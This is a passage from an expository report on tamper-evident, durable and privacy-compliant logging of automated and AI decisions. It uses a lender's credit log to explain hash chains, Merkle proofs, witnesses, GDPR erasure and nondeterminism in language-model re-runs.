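On 6 April 2026, Chaos Labs announced that it was leaving Aave, according to Bankless' *Chaos Labs Announces Departure from Aave Labs* (2026). In its farewell statement, the firm blamed the loss of other contributors, the extra work that a new version of Aave would bring, and a budget that had left the firm losing money for three years. Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, replied that Chaos Labs had also asked to be the only risk provider, and that Aave Labs, the company behind the software, had refused. The March incident may have soured relations, but the statement does not mention it and neither side gives it as the reason.

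The next day, LlamaRisk (2026) described the old arrangement as a "closed-source black box" and offered to replace it with software that Aave would own. Chaos Labs' oracles published nothing after 8 April. LlamaRisk and Aave Labs took over the manual controls, and both must sign each change. This restored review by a second party, but it requires the slow manual work that the oracles had been built to avoid.

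LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Upgrade PT Risk Oracle to Protocol-Owned Infrastructure on CRE* sets out the first automated replacement. The proposal was still at the feedback stage in late July 2026 and covers a different group of assets. The cap on wstETH and similar tokens is to follow. Each update would come with a signed report identifying the program that produced it, and the calculation's settings would be on the blockchain. An auditor with access to the code could then repeat the calculation. However, in its April statement LlamaRisk promises access only to Aave Labs and "trusted partners", so the public would still have to trust someone else's check.

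The new design would not bring back human review of each automated update. A report would reach the blockchain and take effect in a single transaction, after checks on delay, expiry, repetition and range similar to those the March update passed. The more relevant protection is a limit on how far one update can lower the price of the collateral. LlamaRisk's tests used a limit of 0.1 percentage points, but that limit is part of the calculation for the first group of assets, and LlamaRisk has not yet specified an equivalent for wstETH.

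## Making the log tamper-evident and durable

Outsiders could reconstruct Aave's faulty update because many independent computers hold copies of the blockchain. The lender keeps its log on its own servers, where an administrator or an intruder can edit it. After the woman complains, someone at the lender might want to replace "income too irregular" in her record with a stronger reason. Whether anyone would notice the change depends on several protections, each covering a threat that the others miss.

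### A chain of hashes

In a hash chain, each entry carries a hash computed from its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the content of entry i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous hash. Each hash therefore depends on its own entry and every earlier one.

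In this example, the log has three decision records, and someone changes the reason in the second, the woman's, to "undisclosed debts". The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Record | Content | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0416 | Score 0.11, approved | 4e07… | 4e07… |
| 0417 | Score 0.22, declined, "undisclosed debts" | 6b17… | d90e… |
| 0418 | Score 0.41, declined | a35c… | 12f8… |

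An auditor who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch at record 0417. If the culprit also replaces the stored hash of 0417 with d90e…, the mismatch moves to record 0418, because the stored hash of 0418 depended on the original hash of 0417, 6b17…. Deleting record 0417 or swapping it with a neighbour also breaks the chain.

But two kinds of tampering still go undetected. Someone can delete record 0418, because no later entry depends on it and the two remaining entries still match. They can also recompute every hash from 0417 onwards, because the formula is public and needs no secret. An ordinary computer can recompute the hashes of a million short entries in seconds. Microsoft's *Merkle Chain for Audit Tamper Evidence*, a design note for a toolkit that governs AI agents, uses a plain hash chain and states that it gives "no protection against a complete chain replacement" without an anchor outside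 the system.

### Keys and forward security

The lender can make the chain much harder to recompute by attaching a message authentication code to each entry, which is a short tag computed from the entry and a secret key. Anyone who checks the tags needs the same key, so they could also forge them. A digital signature avoids this by using a private key for signing and a public one for checking, so an auditor can verify the log without being able to forge it.

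Signing the hash chain doesn't protect the log if the key is stored on the logging server, because an intruder who takes over the server can sign the edited chain. The lender can keep the key in a separate signing service run by different administrators. That service has to store the number and hash of the last entry it signed, and reject any different entry with a number it has already used. Otherwise the intruder could send it the altered records to sign.

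Some machines have to protect their logs alone because they are often offline. The scheme that Schneier and Kelsey published in 1998 limits what an intruder gains by stealing such a machine's key. The machine and a trusted computer elsewhere start with a shared secret, A₀. After each entry, the machine computes a new key from the old one and erases the old one:

Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash", Aⱼ)

Nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards. An intruder who breaks in after entry 417 finds A₄₁₈ but can't work out A₄₁₇, so they can't produce a valid tag for an altered entry 417. Cryptographers call this forward security, and it protects only the entries the machine finished before the break-in. The trusted computer still has A₀, so it can compute every later key and check the whole log.

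Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, identify two attacks on this scheme. In a truncation attack, the intruder deletes the latest entries, which probably include traces of the break-in, and leaves the rest with their valid tags. The intruder can't add valid entries to the shortened log without the erased keys, so Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted computer to notice at its next contact. Ma and Tsudik object that it will notice only if it knows how many entries to expect. If the machine logs events as they happen, a short log may just mean that few events occurred. A properly closed log ends with a special final entry, so truncation is a danger only to logs still in use.

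Their other attack works when a reader verifies the hash chain but asks the trusted computer to confirm only the last tag. An intruder with the current key can alter old entries, recompute the chain and produce a valid last tag. The tags on the altered entries no longer match, so checking every tag would expose the change.

To prevent truncation, Ma and Tsudik combine each new tag into one running tag and erase the individual ones. To cut off the last ten entries, an intruder would have to remove those entries' tags from the running tag, which is computationally infeasible. The drawback is that a failed check shows that the log has changed but not where.

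### Logging at high speed

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) addresses that drawback with a system called Nitro. It records operating-system events on Linux, such as which program opened which file. The lender might use such a log to find out who edited a policy file. Nitro keeps a running tag in memory and occasionally saves an encrypted copy of it with the log. These copies help an auditor identify the entries that precede any alteration. If they weren't encrypted, an intruder could delete the end of the log and restore the saved tag that matched the remaining entries.

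A busy server produces these events far faster than a lender makes loan decisions, and an overloaded logger drops some events. The researchers ran seven stress tests on virtual machines with 36 processor cores each.

| System | Tamper-evident? | Log data lost, lowest and highest of seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit | No | 0% to 5% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | Yes | 10% to 52% |
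| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2% |

eAudit lost far more data once the researchers added cryptography to it, although Nitro uses the same cryptography and lost very little. They credit Nitro's result to designing the logging and the cryptography together. Among other things, each processor core signs its own entries, so cores don't queue for a shared key. These are the developers' own tests, but the gap is wide enough to be a warning for anyone adding signatures to an existing logger. An organisation should measure how many entries it loses under load before and after, because a signature can't protect an entry that the logger has already dropped.

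### Merkle trees

Chains are awkward for checking a single entry. To prove that the woman's record is in the log, the lender would have to give her lawyer data for every later entry so he could follow the chain to its end. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that such a proof might take 800 megabytes for a random entry in a log of 80 million, while their alternative needs about 3 kilobytes.

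It uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one is left. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                    root
              /              \
         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
     h12       h34        h56       h78
    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Each hash in the bottom row comes from one entry, and each hash above it comes from the two below. The root therefore depends on all eight entries. Suppose the woman's record is entry 3. The lender gives her lawyer the record along with h4, h12 and h5678, which together are called an inclusion proof. He then checks it in four steps:

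1. Hash the record to get h3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Combine h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Combine h1234 with h5678, and compare the result with the root that the lender has signed.

If anyone has altered the record since the lender signed that root, the results won't match. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 2²⁰ entries, or just over a million, needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. Crosby and Wallach explain that a plain chain gives no way to skip the entries in between, although Microsoft's note says its plain chain has similarly short proofs.

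A tree must hash log entries differently from pairs of hashes. Otherwise, someone could present the pair h1 and h2 as a log entry, and the proof for it would succeed. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) prevents this by putting a 0 byte in front of every entry and a 1 byte in front of every pair of hashes before hashing them.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had six entries. That root combined h1234 and h56. Now that the log has eight entries, the lender sends h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor uses h1234 and h56 to recompute the old root, and all three hashes to recompute the new one. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged. If someone had altered entry 3 in the meantime, h1234 would have changed, and the lender could not find hashes that produced both roots.

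A checkpoint is a signed statement of a log's size and root. An auditor who has kept an old checkpoint can detect both changes that a plain chain misses. A log with its end cut off has fewer entries than the checkpoint states, and a recomputed log fails the consistency proof. But the auditor has to ask for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach stress that if an operator knows nobody will check a particular checkpoint, the operator can tamper with the entries it covers. Auditors don't need to check every checkpoint, because random checks are very likely to catch an operator who tampers regularly before long.

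Crosby and Wallach also use the tree to prove that a search has found every matching entry. Each hash in the tree can include a summary of the entries below it, such as the largest loan among them. If an auditor asks for all loans above €15,000, the lender can skip any branch whose largest loan is smaller, and the auditor can verify from the hashes that it skipped no matching loans. The lender has to choose the summaries when it starts the log, and the search can still miss a loan recorded with the wrong amount.

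### Two histories for two readers

Even with signatures and proofs, an operator can keep two logs. The lender could show its regulator a log in which the officer wrote "undisclosed debts" and show the woman's lawyer another with the original words. Each log would have its own signed root and pass every check described so far. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can defeat their auditing by showing different readers inconsistent views, but they leave the remedy outside their specification.

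The regulator and the lawyer could expose the lender by comparing their checkpoints. If two checkpoints have the same size but different roots, the lender's signatures on them prove that it kept two histories. If the sizes differ, the regulator and the lawyer can demand a consistency proof between the two, which the lender can't supply. Crosby and Wallach suggest that readers routinely pass checkpoints to one another, or that the operator publish them somewhere everyone sees the same copy, such as a newspaper.

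Having outside parties, called witnesses, compare checkpoints on everyone's behalf is more convenient. A witness stores the last checkpoint it accepted, requires a consistency proof for the next one, and countersigns only if the proof succeeds. Readers reject any checkpoint that lacks enough countersignatures.

The number of countersignatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Suppose there are three witnesses, A, B and C, and readers require two countersignatures. If B is dishonest, the lender can have A and B sign one history, and B and C sign the other. With four witnesses and three required countersignatures, any two groups of signers share at least two members, so the lender would need at least two dishonest witnesses to get both histories signed. The log can also keep running while one witness is offline.

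Witnesses have little work to do and don't need access to applicants' details, since they receive only sizes, hashes and signatures. The lender could ask its external auditor and a trade association to act as witnesses. If it issues a checkpoint every hour, it could still rewrite entries added since the last one unnoticed, because no witness has seen a checkpoint that covers them. Dated, countersigned checkpoints also give the lender outside evidence of when a record existed, which Brömme wants.

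### Where to keep the log

Detecting an alteration doesn't bring back the original entry. Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography can't prevent deletion, and that preventing it requires write-once media or a paper printout. They mention Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who tracked an intruder through his laboratory's computers and attached a printer to one of them so that the record couldn't be deleted. The lender has three main options, which it can combine.

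| Option | Whom readers must trust | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The device's maker and the people with access to it | Special equipment or a storage service; no way to correct or free up space early |
| Transparency log (a Merkle tree that outsiders can check) | Enough honest witnesses, and at least one reader who checks | Running the log, recruiting witnesses and auditing regularly |
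| Public blockchain | The majority of whatever secures the network, such as computing power or deposited funds | Transaction fees, delay and technical complexity |

Some write-once products use ordinary hard disks with software that refuses to overwrite files, so an insider who can reach the disks may get around it. In their slides, Crosby and Wallach note that the security of such appliances depends on their operating correctly, whereas a cryptographic log can provide proof that it has operated correctly. Write-once storage is still useful for keeping a copy that survives an intruder's attempt to wipe the server.

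A blockchain removes the need to recruit witnesses, because everyone can see the same public entries. Microsoft considered one for its toolkit but rejected it because of the operational complexity and delay. The lender could get most of the benefit by publishing one checkpoint a day on a blockchain, which takes one small transaction no matter how many loans it decides. This would also keep applicants' records off a public ledger.

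Certificate Transparency's version 2.0 is only an experimental specification for website certificates. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has been working on a more general design for transparency logs, called SCITT. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out this design, in which each logged statement carries the signature of a single issuer. The IETF published it in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the entry level of its standards track. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, a companion document on programming interfaces was updated on 26 June and was in the editors' queue for publication. An early draft listed on the same page proposes receipts for the sessions of AI agents.

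A lender would do best with a transparency log, a few witnesses and a second copy on write-once storage. If someone rewrote the log, the witnesses would expose the change and the lender could recover the original from the copy. A blockchain adds little once the lender has found witnesses that both its regulator and its customers accept.

### When a system may say that a record exists

Programs usually hand a new record to the operating system, which keeps it in memory for a while before writing it to disk. A power cut in that interval destroys the record, even if the lender has already told the applicant the outcome. Beshane argues that no system can both acknowledge a decision before storing its record and guarantee that the record will survive a crash.

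His prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, returns a signed receipt for every decision, containing the record's sequence number and a field showing whether the record is durable. In buffered mode, it issues the receipt without waiting for the disk and marks the record as not durable. In its other two modes, it forces the record to disk first and signs the receipt only if the operating system reports success. If a write fails, the prototype stops accepting new decisions, because continuing would leave a gap in the sequence.

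Beshane measured the overhead on an Apple M4 Pro computer, with four threads sending 2,048-byte requests. Each figure is the median of 20 runs.

| Mode | Requests per second | Median delay | Delay that 1% of requests exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check with no record | 1,717,597 | 0.001 ms | 0.003 ms |
| Buffered record | 27,193 | 0.14 ms | 0.24 ms |
| Record's data forced to disk | 240 | 16.0 ms | 34.0 ms |
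| Data and file details forced to disk | 244 | 16.0 ms | 29.7 ms |

Forcing each record to disk cut the prototype's speed from about 27,193 requests a second to about 242. Most of the 16-millisecond delay comes from the four threads waiting for one another, because the prototype writes records one at a time to keep them in order. The median delay was about 4 milliseconds with one thread and 32 with eight, while the number of requests per second hardly changed.

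The slowdown is negligible for the lender, which makes a few thousand decisions a month and could log about 870,000 an hour at 242 records a second. The lender should force every record to disk before it tells anyone the outcome. A company whose agents make thousands of tool calls a second would need another approach, such as forcing records to disk in groups and acknowledging each group together, which Beshane did not test.

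Beshane's figures come from one machine and one simple policy that looks for patterns in text, with no network involved, and a different disk could give very different results. They are still more credible than the figures for the previous version of RuntimeGuard-AI. Beshane reports that the software he released with his earlier paper did not reproduce the paper's performance claims, so he rebuilt the system around claims he could test. This time he chose the main comparison in advance and stored hashes of the code and raw results.

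If the same request arrives twice with the same identifier and content, the prototype returns the original decision and writes no new record. This wouldn't have helped the man who submitted a frozen form twice on 3 June and got two different outcomes, because his submissions reached different servers and the prototype doesn't coordinate decisions across machines.

Even a "durable" record exists only on one computer's disk, where a fire or a hardware fault can destroy it. The lender should therefore claim only what the steps it has completed support. It can say that the record is on disk once the write has succeeded. It can say that the record would survive the loss of the server only after copying it to another site, and that outsiders would detect an alteration only after a witness has countersigned a checkpoint covering the record. A log can also be tamper-evident without being durable.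 Nitro signs entries immediately but may hold them in memory for about a second before writing them out, so a power cut during that time would lose them.

Receipts are also useful to the people a decision affects. When a Certificate Transparency log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp. Anyone who has that timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the log can't provide one, the timestamp is evidence that the log misbehaved. The lender could include a similar receipt in its refusal letters. If record 0417 later disappeared, the woman could prove that the lender had logged it.

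### False entries

None of these protections can correct a false entry or supply one that nobody wrote. Beshane's prototype, for example, doesn't check the user identities and times that the calling program supplies. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious program can insert "garbage" into their log, and promise only that nobody can hide or change it afterwards without detection.

An intruder who understands this will leave the old entries alone and take over the program that writes new ones. The lender can make that harder by limiting which programs may write to the log and by checking the scores against the supplier's records.

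Certificate Transparency has the same limitation, since a wrongly issued certificate gets a valid entry. It relies on website owners to search the logs for certificates in their own names, because they know which ones they requested. Similarly, the woman knows what she earns, so she could spot a wrong income figure in her record more easily than any auditor, provided that the lender lets her see it.

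## Keeping, redacting and erasing logged data

The safeguards that stop the lender from quietly changing the woman's record also make it harder to delete data that the lender has a duty to erase. The inputs behind her score include her income, her debts and her employer. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation must erase personal data once it no longer needs them, and people can also request erasure. If the lender had written her income directly into the hash chain, removing it would break the chain just as tampering would.

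### How long records must last

Several laws set retention periods, and they cover different data.

| Data | Period | Legal source |
|---|---|---|
| Logs that the provider of a high-risk AI system controls | At least six months | AI Act, Article 19 |
| Logs that the deployer (the organisation using the system) controls | At least six months | AI Act, Article 26 |
| The provider's documentation of the system | Ten years | AI Act, Article 18 |
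| Customers' identification and transaction data in finance | At least five years after the business relationship ends | EU anti-money-laundering law |
| Any personal data | Until the purpose is achieved and any legal retention period has ended | GDPR, storage limitation |

The two six-month rules appear in activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and in SpringLex's copy of Article 26 (2024). The ten-year figure comes from a guide by Flux Point Studios, a vendor. The last two rows come from *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities.

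Data protection law can override the six-month minimum. Providers that are financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation financial services law already requires.

Six months would be too short for the lender. A loan approved in June 2026 might default the following spring, and the change record for version 15 schedules a check of its prediction for 1 September 2027. But the five-year rule doesn't justify keeping everything that long, because it covers identification and transactions, not the inputs to a credit score, and a declined applicant may never have had a business relationship with the lender.

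The lender therefore needs a purpose and a deletion date for each field. It can keep old policy versions indefinitely, since they contain no applicant's data. It should also suspend deletion for any case under complaint. Otherwise it could delete the evidence while the woman waits for an answer.

### Deleting the content and keeping the chain

The usual solution is to keep personal content out of the chain. For each application, the lender's decision service would:

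1. Generate a long random value, r, and a new encryption key.
2. Compute c = H(r ‖ x), where x is the applicant's data.
3. Encrypt x and r with the key, and store the result in an ordinary database.
4. Write c into the log entry, and add the entry to the chain.

The value c is a commitment. The lender can't later pass off different data as the original, because it can't feasibly find other data that produce the same c. Someone who sees only c can't work out the data. To check a stored record, an auditor with access to the key decrypts x and r and recomputes c. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) describes a log that also records inputs and outputs as commitments, in entries whose size doesn't depend on the length of the input.

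To erase the data, the lender destroys the key and any other copy of r. The chain still verifies because it only ever contained c. Destroying the key also makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including copies on backup tapes and write-once storage that the lender couldn't delete. This works only if the lender stores the keys where it can erase them and keeps them out of those backups.

### Redaction in aiAuthZ

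Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that decides whether an AI agent may make a particular tool call. It adds every decision to a hash chain and encrypts messages, arguments and results before storing them. Once a retention period ends, the gateway redacts old entries as follows:

1. It finds the rows older than the retention period.
2. It clears the columns that hold encrypted content.
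3. It stamps those rows as redacted but doesn't delete them.
4. It adds an entry to the chain recording the redaction.

Each row's hash covers the decision and a digest (a hash) of the content, but not the encrypted content itself. If the lender used this scheme, redaction would change the woman's record like this:

| Part of record 0417 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the previous record | 4e07… | 4e07… |
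| Decision | Refer to a person | Refer to a person |
| Digest of the inputs | b2f4… | b2f4… |
| Encrypted inputs | Present | Empty |
| Status | Active | Redacted |
| Hash of this record | 6b17… | 6b17… |

Without the new entry in step 4, an insider could blank an embarrassing record and call it routine redaction. An auditor should match every empty record to a redaction entry and check that the retention period had ended.

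Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", a term that normally means destroying a key. But aiAuthZ encrypts everything under one master key, which it has to keep because newer rows depend on it. It erases the encrypted data instead, so anyone with an old backup and the master key can still read what was erased. A separate key for each applicant would fix this, but the lender would then have to manage many thousands of keys.

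The digest that stays in the chain is a bigger weakness. Kodathala says that redacted content becomes "unrecoverable", but doesn't mention adding a random value to the content before hashing it. Without that value, an attacker may be able to recover short or predictable content by guessing.

### Why a plain hash does not anonymise

An attacker can't reverse a hash but can hash every plausible value and see which one matches. A nine-digit identity number has 10⁹ possible values, so an attacker who computes a billion hashes a second can try them all in about one second. An income rounded to the nearest €100 takes far less time, because there are only a few thousand plausible values. Hashing the whole application together makes guessing harder, but a former partner might know everything on the form except the income.

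The random value r prevents this. If r is 256 bits long, the attacker would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ values of r for each guess at the data, which is impossible in practice. The lender must keep r secret, because an attacker who found it in the log could add it to each guess and finish about as quickly as if r had not been used. Many password databases, by contrast, store their salts (random values added before hashing) beside the hashes.

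Plain hashes also show which records match. *Audit hygiene & GDPR retention*, from the documentation for the logging tool laravel-ai-guardrails, describes a privacy setting that stores only a SHA-256 hash of each prompt, and notes that "identical prompts still correlate". This is sometimes useful, as when the man submitted a frozen form twice on 3 June and the matching input hashes showed that his details had not changed. With a fresh r for each submission, the two commitments would differ, and an investigator would have to decrypt both records to compare them.

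A hash computed with one secret key for the whole log would preserve such comparisons and still stop outsiders from guessing the original data. But if the lender destroyed that key to erase one applicant's data, it could no longer check everyone else's. Fresh random values are better for a log that has to support individual erasure.

They also protect other applicants when the lender proves that a record is in the log. The inclusion proof for the woman's record contains h4, the hash of the next applicant's record. If that record were predictable enough, her lawyer could test guesses about the applicant's finances against h4.

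### The EDPB's guidelines on blockchains

The EDPB adopted the final version of its guidelines on 7 July 2026, after a public consultation on a draft from April 2025. It advises against storing personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. Organisations cannot excuse a failure to delete data by saying that their technology makes deletion impossible. If they haven't planned for deletion, they may have to delete the whole chain.

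The guidelines assess the main technical measures separately.

| What is on the chain | While the key or original data exist | After the organisation deletes them |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted data | Still personal data | Unreadable until someone breaks the encryption or uses a leaked key |
| Salted or keyed hash | Still personal data | Should no longer be linkable to the original, if the method is sound and no secret leaked |
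| Perfectly hiding commitment | Can confirm the original data | Useless for recovering or recognising the data |

A commitment is "perfectly hiding" if it is equally compatible with every possible value, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal the right one. The SHA-256 commitment described earlier is not perfectly hiding, because its secrecy depends on guessing being too slow. But a perfectly hiding scheme relies on a hard computation to stop the lender from substituting other data, so a future advance in computing could weaken the log as evidence.

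The EDPB prefers a blockchain that holds only proof that data existed, such as a commitment or a keyed hash, with the data kept elsewhere. But later in the same document it advises against putting "hashed data" on a blockchain, without making an exception for keyed hashes. A cautious organisation would therefore use a perfectly hiding commitment.

This advice only partly applies to the lender's log, because some of the guidelines don't cover chains that a single organisation runs for itself. The EDPB still expects such an organisation to assess whether it needs a chain when it processes personal data, and says the same measures could be useful. Even a careful design isn't guaranteed to be legal. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) turned down requests to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant.

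The test for anonymous data may also change. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026) reports that the board has drafted anonymisation guidelines to replace a 2014 test. The consultation runs until 30 October 2026, and the result could affect whether a leftover commitment counts as personal data.

Correcting an error can raise the same difficulty as erasing data. According to the EDPB, a later entry that cancels an earlier one is sometimes enough, even though the original stays visible. In other cases, the organisation must erase the wrong data. For example, if the woman's record contained someone else's debts, a note to disregard them might not be enough.

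### What the lender loses

After the lender erases the woman's inputs, nobody can re-run her decision or explain her score of 0.22, because both require those inputs. If she then complained, the lender could show that version 14 referred applications with her score, but not that the score was based on the right income.

Removing the inputs may not be enough to make the record anonymous. Someone could match her application number, the €9,000 loan amount and the exact times to her refusal letter. The lender would have to put these in the encrypted part from the start, leaving little in the chain except the record's number, the policy hash and the commitment. The EDPB accepts that a transaction anonymised in this way will probably be useless for its original purpose. It stays in the chain only so that people can verify the rest.

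Erasure also affects the evidence for policy changes. The change record for version 15 links to a stored copy of the applications used in its backtest. Once the lender deletes some of them, the copy no longer matches its hash and another team can't reproduce the backtest exactly. The lender can keep the totals for each group of applicants, which are enough to recompute the estimated default rate of 2.53 per cent but not to check whether the totals themselves are correct.

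Before the inputs are deleted, an outside auditor could re-run a random sample of May's decisions and sign a report of how many gave the same result. People would have to trust the auditor afterwards, but that is better than having only the lender's word.

### Who may read the log

A log that can be used to explain thousands of credit decisions also contains the financial details of thousands of people. The EDPB lists access controls and records of access among the mechanisms an organisation should consider. Most readers of the lender's log don't need the personal content. A witness needs only checkpoints, and an engineer tracing a faulty rollout needs policy hashes and times. A complaints handler needs the full record, but only for the case being handled.

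Encryption makes these limits easier to enforce. If a separate service holds the keys, it can release one key for one case and record who asked, when and for what purpose. The lender should protect this access log as carefully as the decision log, because an officer who looks up a neighbour's debts has a reason to delete the record of it. The access log also contains personal data about employees, so it needs a retention period too.

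Destroying a key has no effect on a spreadsheet that someone exported the month before. When the lender erases the woman's data, it can use the access log to find out who opened her record and ask them about other copies. The log doesn't record what they did with the information.

Some content should never enter the log. waxseal, an open-source logging library for AI agents, can remove passwords and access keys before it hashes an entry or writes it to disk. The hash then covers the redacted text, so the lender has no secret to erase later. However, an auditor can't confirm what the removed text was, which is acceptable for a password but not for an applicant's income.

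### When a new format makes old entries look altered

Suppose the lender adds a "purpose" field to its decision records in July. A careless update to the checking program might add the same field, empty, to older records before hashing them:

```json
{"record":417,"score":0.22}
{"purpose":null,"record":417,"score":0.22}
```

The two lines have different hashes, so every record from before July would appear to have been altered. The developer of waxseal says this happened to a real system that began hashing more fields without marking the format change, and every older entry then failed verification. In August 2026, developers of an agent-memory tool called beads accidentally released a database update. When they went back to the earlier version, the program could not open the newer database, and the only way round the error was to disable the safety check entirely.

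waxseal's remedy is to chain a small fixed header that includes a hash of the content, so adding a field to the content doesn't change how the program checks the chain. Each entry also carries a fingerprint of the header's format. If the program doesn't recognise the fingerprint, it reports the entry as "unverifiable" and not as tampered with. The lender's program should likewise have a separate result for content that the lender has erased.

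An auditor should treat an "unverifiable" entry as suspect until a program that supports its format has checked it. Going by waxseal's published sequence of checks, someone could alter an entry, give it an unknown fingerprint and leave the stored hashes unchanged, and the program would report an unknown format instead of tampering.

The lender therefore has to keep the description of every old format and a working copy of each checking program for as long as it keeps the records. People who read the logs need the descriptions too. According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, Article 13 of the Act requires documentation on how deployers can collect and interpret the logs.

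Hash functions and encryption methods can also become less secure over time, and the EDPB recommends an emergency plan for replacing them. To change its hash function, the lender should close the old log with a final countersigned checkpoint and put that checkpoint in the first entry of the new log. Rehashing the old entries with the new function would destroy the evidence that they had not changed. The lender should switch before anyone breaks the old function, because afterwards a forger might be able to produce altered entries that match the old hashes.

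## Re-running a past decision

As long as the lender still has the woman's inputs, an investigator can run her application through the system again to check the record. If release 6.3 of the supplier's model returns 0.41 for the stored inputs instead of the recorded 0.22, then the inputs, the score or the model version in record 0417 is wrong. The investigator can also change one input, such as her monthly debt payments, to see whether the score changes.

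A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch. If someone entered the wrong income before the model scored her, the re-run will use the same wrong figure and return 0.22 again.

### The rule, the model and the officer

The rule is the easy part to re-run because it is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same result. Anyone who applies the archived version 14 to a score of 0.22 gets "refer to a person". *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) relies on this property to control what AI agents may do. Independent services sign the relevant facts, such as "the software passed its tests", and a fixed policy then determines whether the agent may act. A third party can later check the signatures and re-run the policy.

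Even a simple rule isn't repeatable if it uses the current time or a live exchange rate, unless the log records the value it used.

A conventional scoring model will usually return the same score when re-run if the software around it hasn't changed, but a language model may not. Nobody can re-run a loan officer's decision, because the officer remembers the case, and a colleague who looks at it afresh is making a new decision.

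### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally picks at random among the likely ones. When the temperature setting is 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the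 other 8 as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a total. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on the batch's size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When a request runs alone, two processors share the sum, and the software computes (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four requests, each processor has enough work to handle whole sums, so the software adds a, b, c and d in order.

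Suppose a is 100, the other three numbers are 0.4 each, and the computer keeps three significant digits:

- Shared between two processors: 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8. Their sum, 100.8, rounds to 101.
- In order: 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and the same happens twice more. The result is 100.

Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are usually too small to matter. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards.

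Thinking Machines Lab argues that a language model can give different answers to the same request because the request is processed in a batch with other users' requests, which vary. It says the cause is not parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought, because an identical batch gives identical results. This complicates an audit, since the lender's log can't include the requests that the hosting company's other customers sent at 10:14 on 12 May.

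Re-running a decision sometimes changes only the wording of the output, but it can also change the answer. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the load on a server changed the model's answer on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5 per cent.

### What repeatable output costs

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the operations so that each request's sums run in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 seconds with the first version and 42 with an improved one.

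Two widely used programs for running language models, SGLang and vLLM, have since adopted batch invariance, which means that a request's output doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. SGLang's deterministic mode was 34 per cent slower on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The mode also accepts a random seed for each request, so even randomly sampled text becomes repeatable. vLLM's documentation, *Batch Invariance*, still labels the equivalent mode a beta, though developers have tested it on several dozen models.

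Estimates of the slowdown differ widely. LMSYS tested a small model on one graphics chip. Xin and colleagues ran larger models on four and found that SGLang's mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per token as normal, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. Their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long.

Other designs make output repeatable only for the requests that need it. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text at full speed, verifies it and rolls back if the check fails. Its overhead is roughly proportional to the share of traffic that needs repeatable output, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *BlockLock* (2026) reports adding 0.5 to 0.8 per cent to the time of ordinary padded batches in tests with four requests at a time.

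A lender with a few thousand applications a month could tolerate even a tenfold slowdown. If it runs its own language model, it should turn on the deterministic mode and test it under varying load.

### What to keep for a re-run

Xin and colleagues express a model's output as a function:

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

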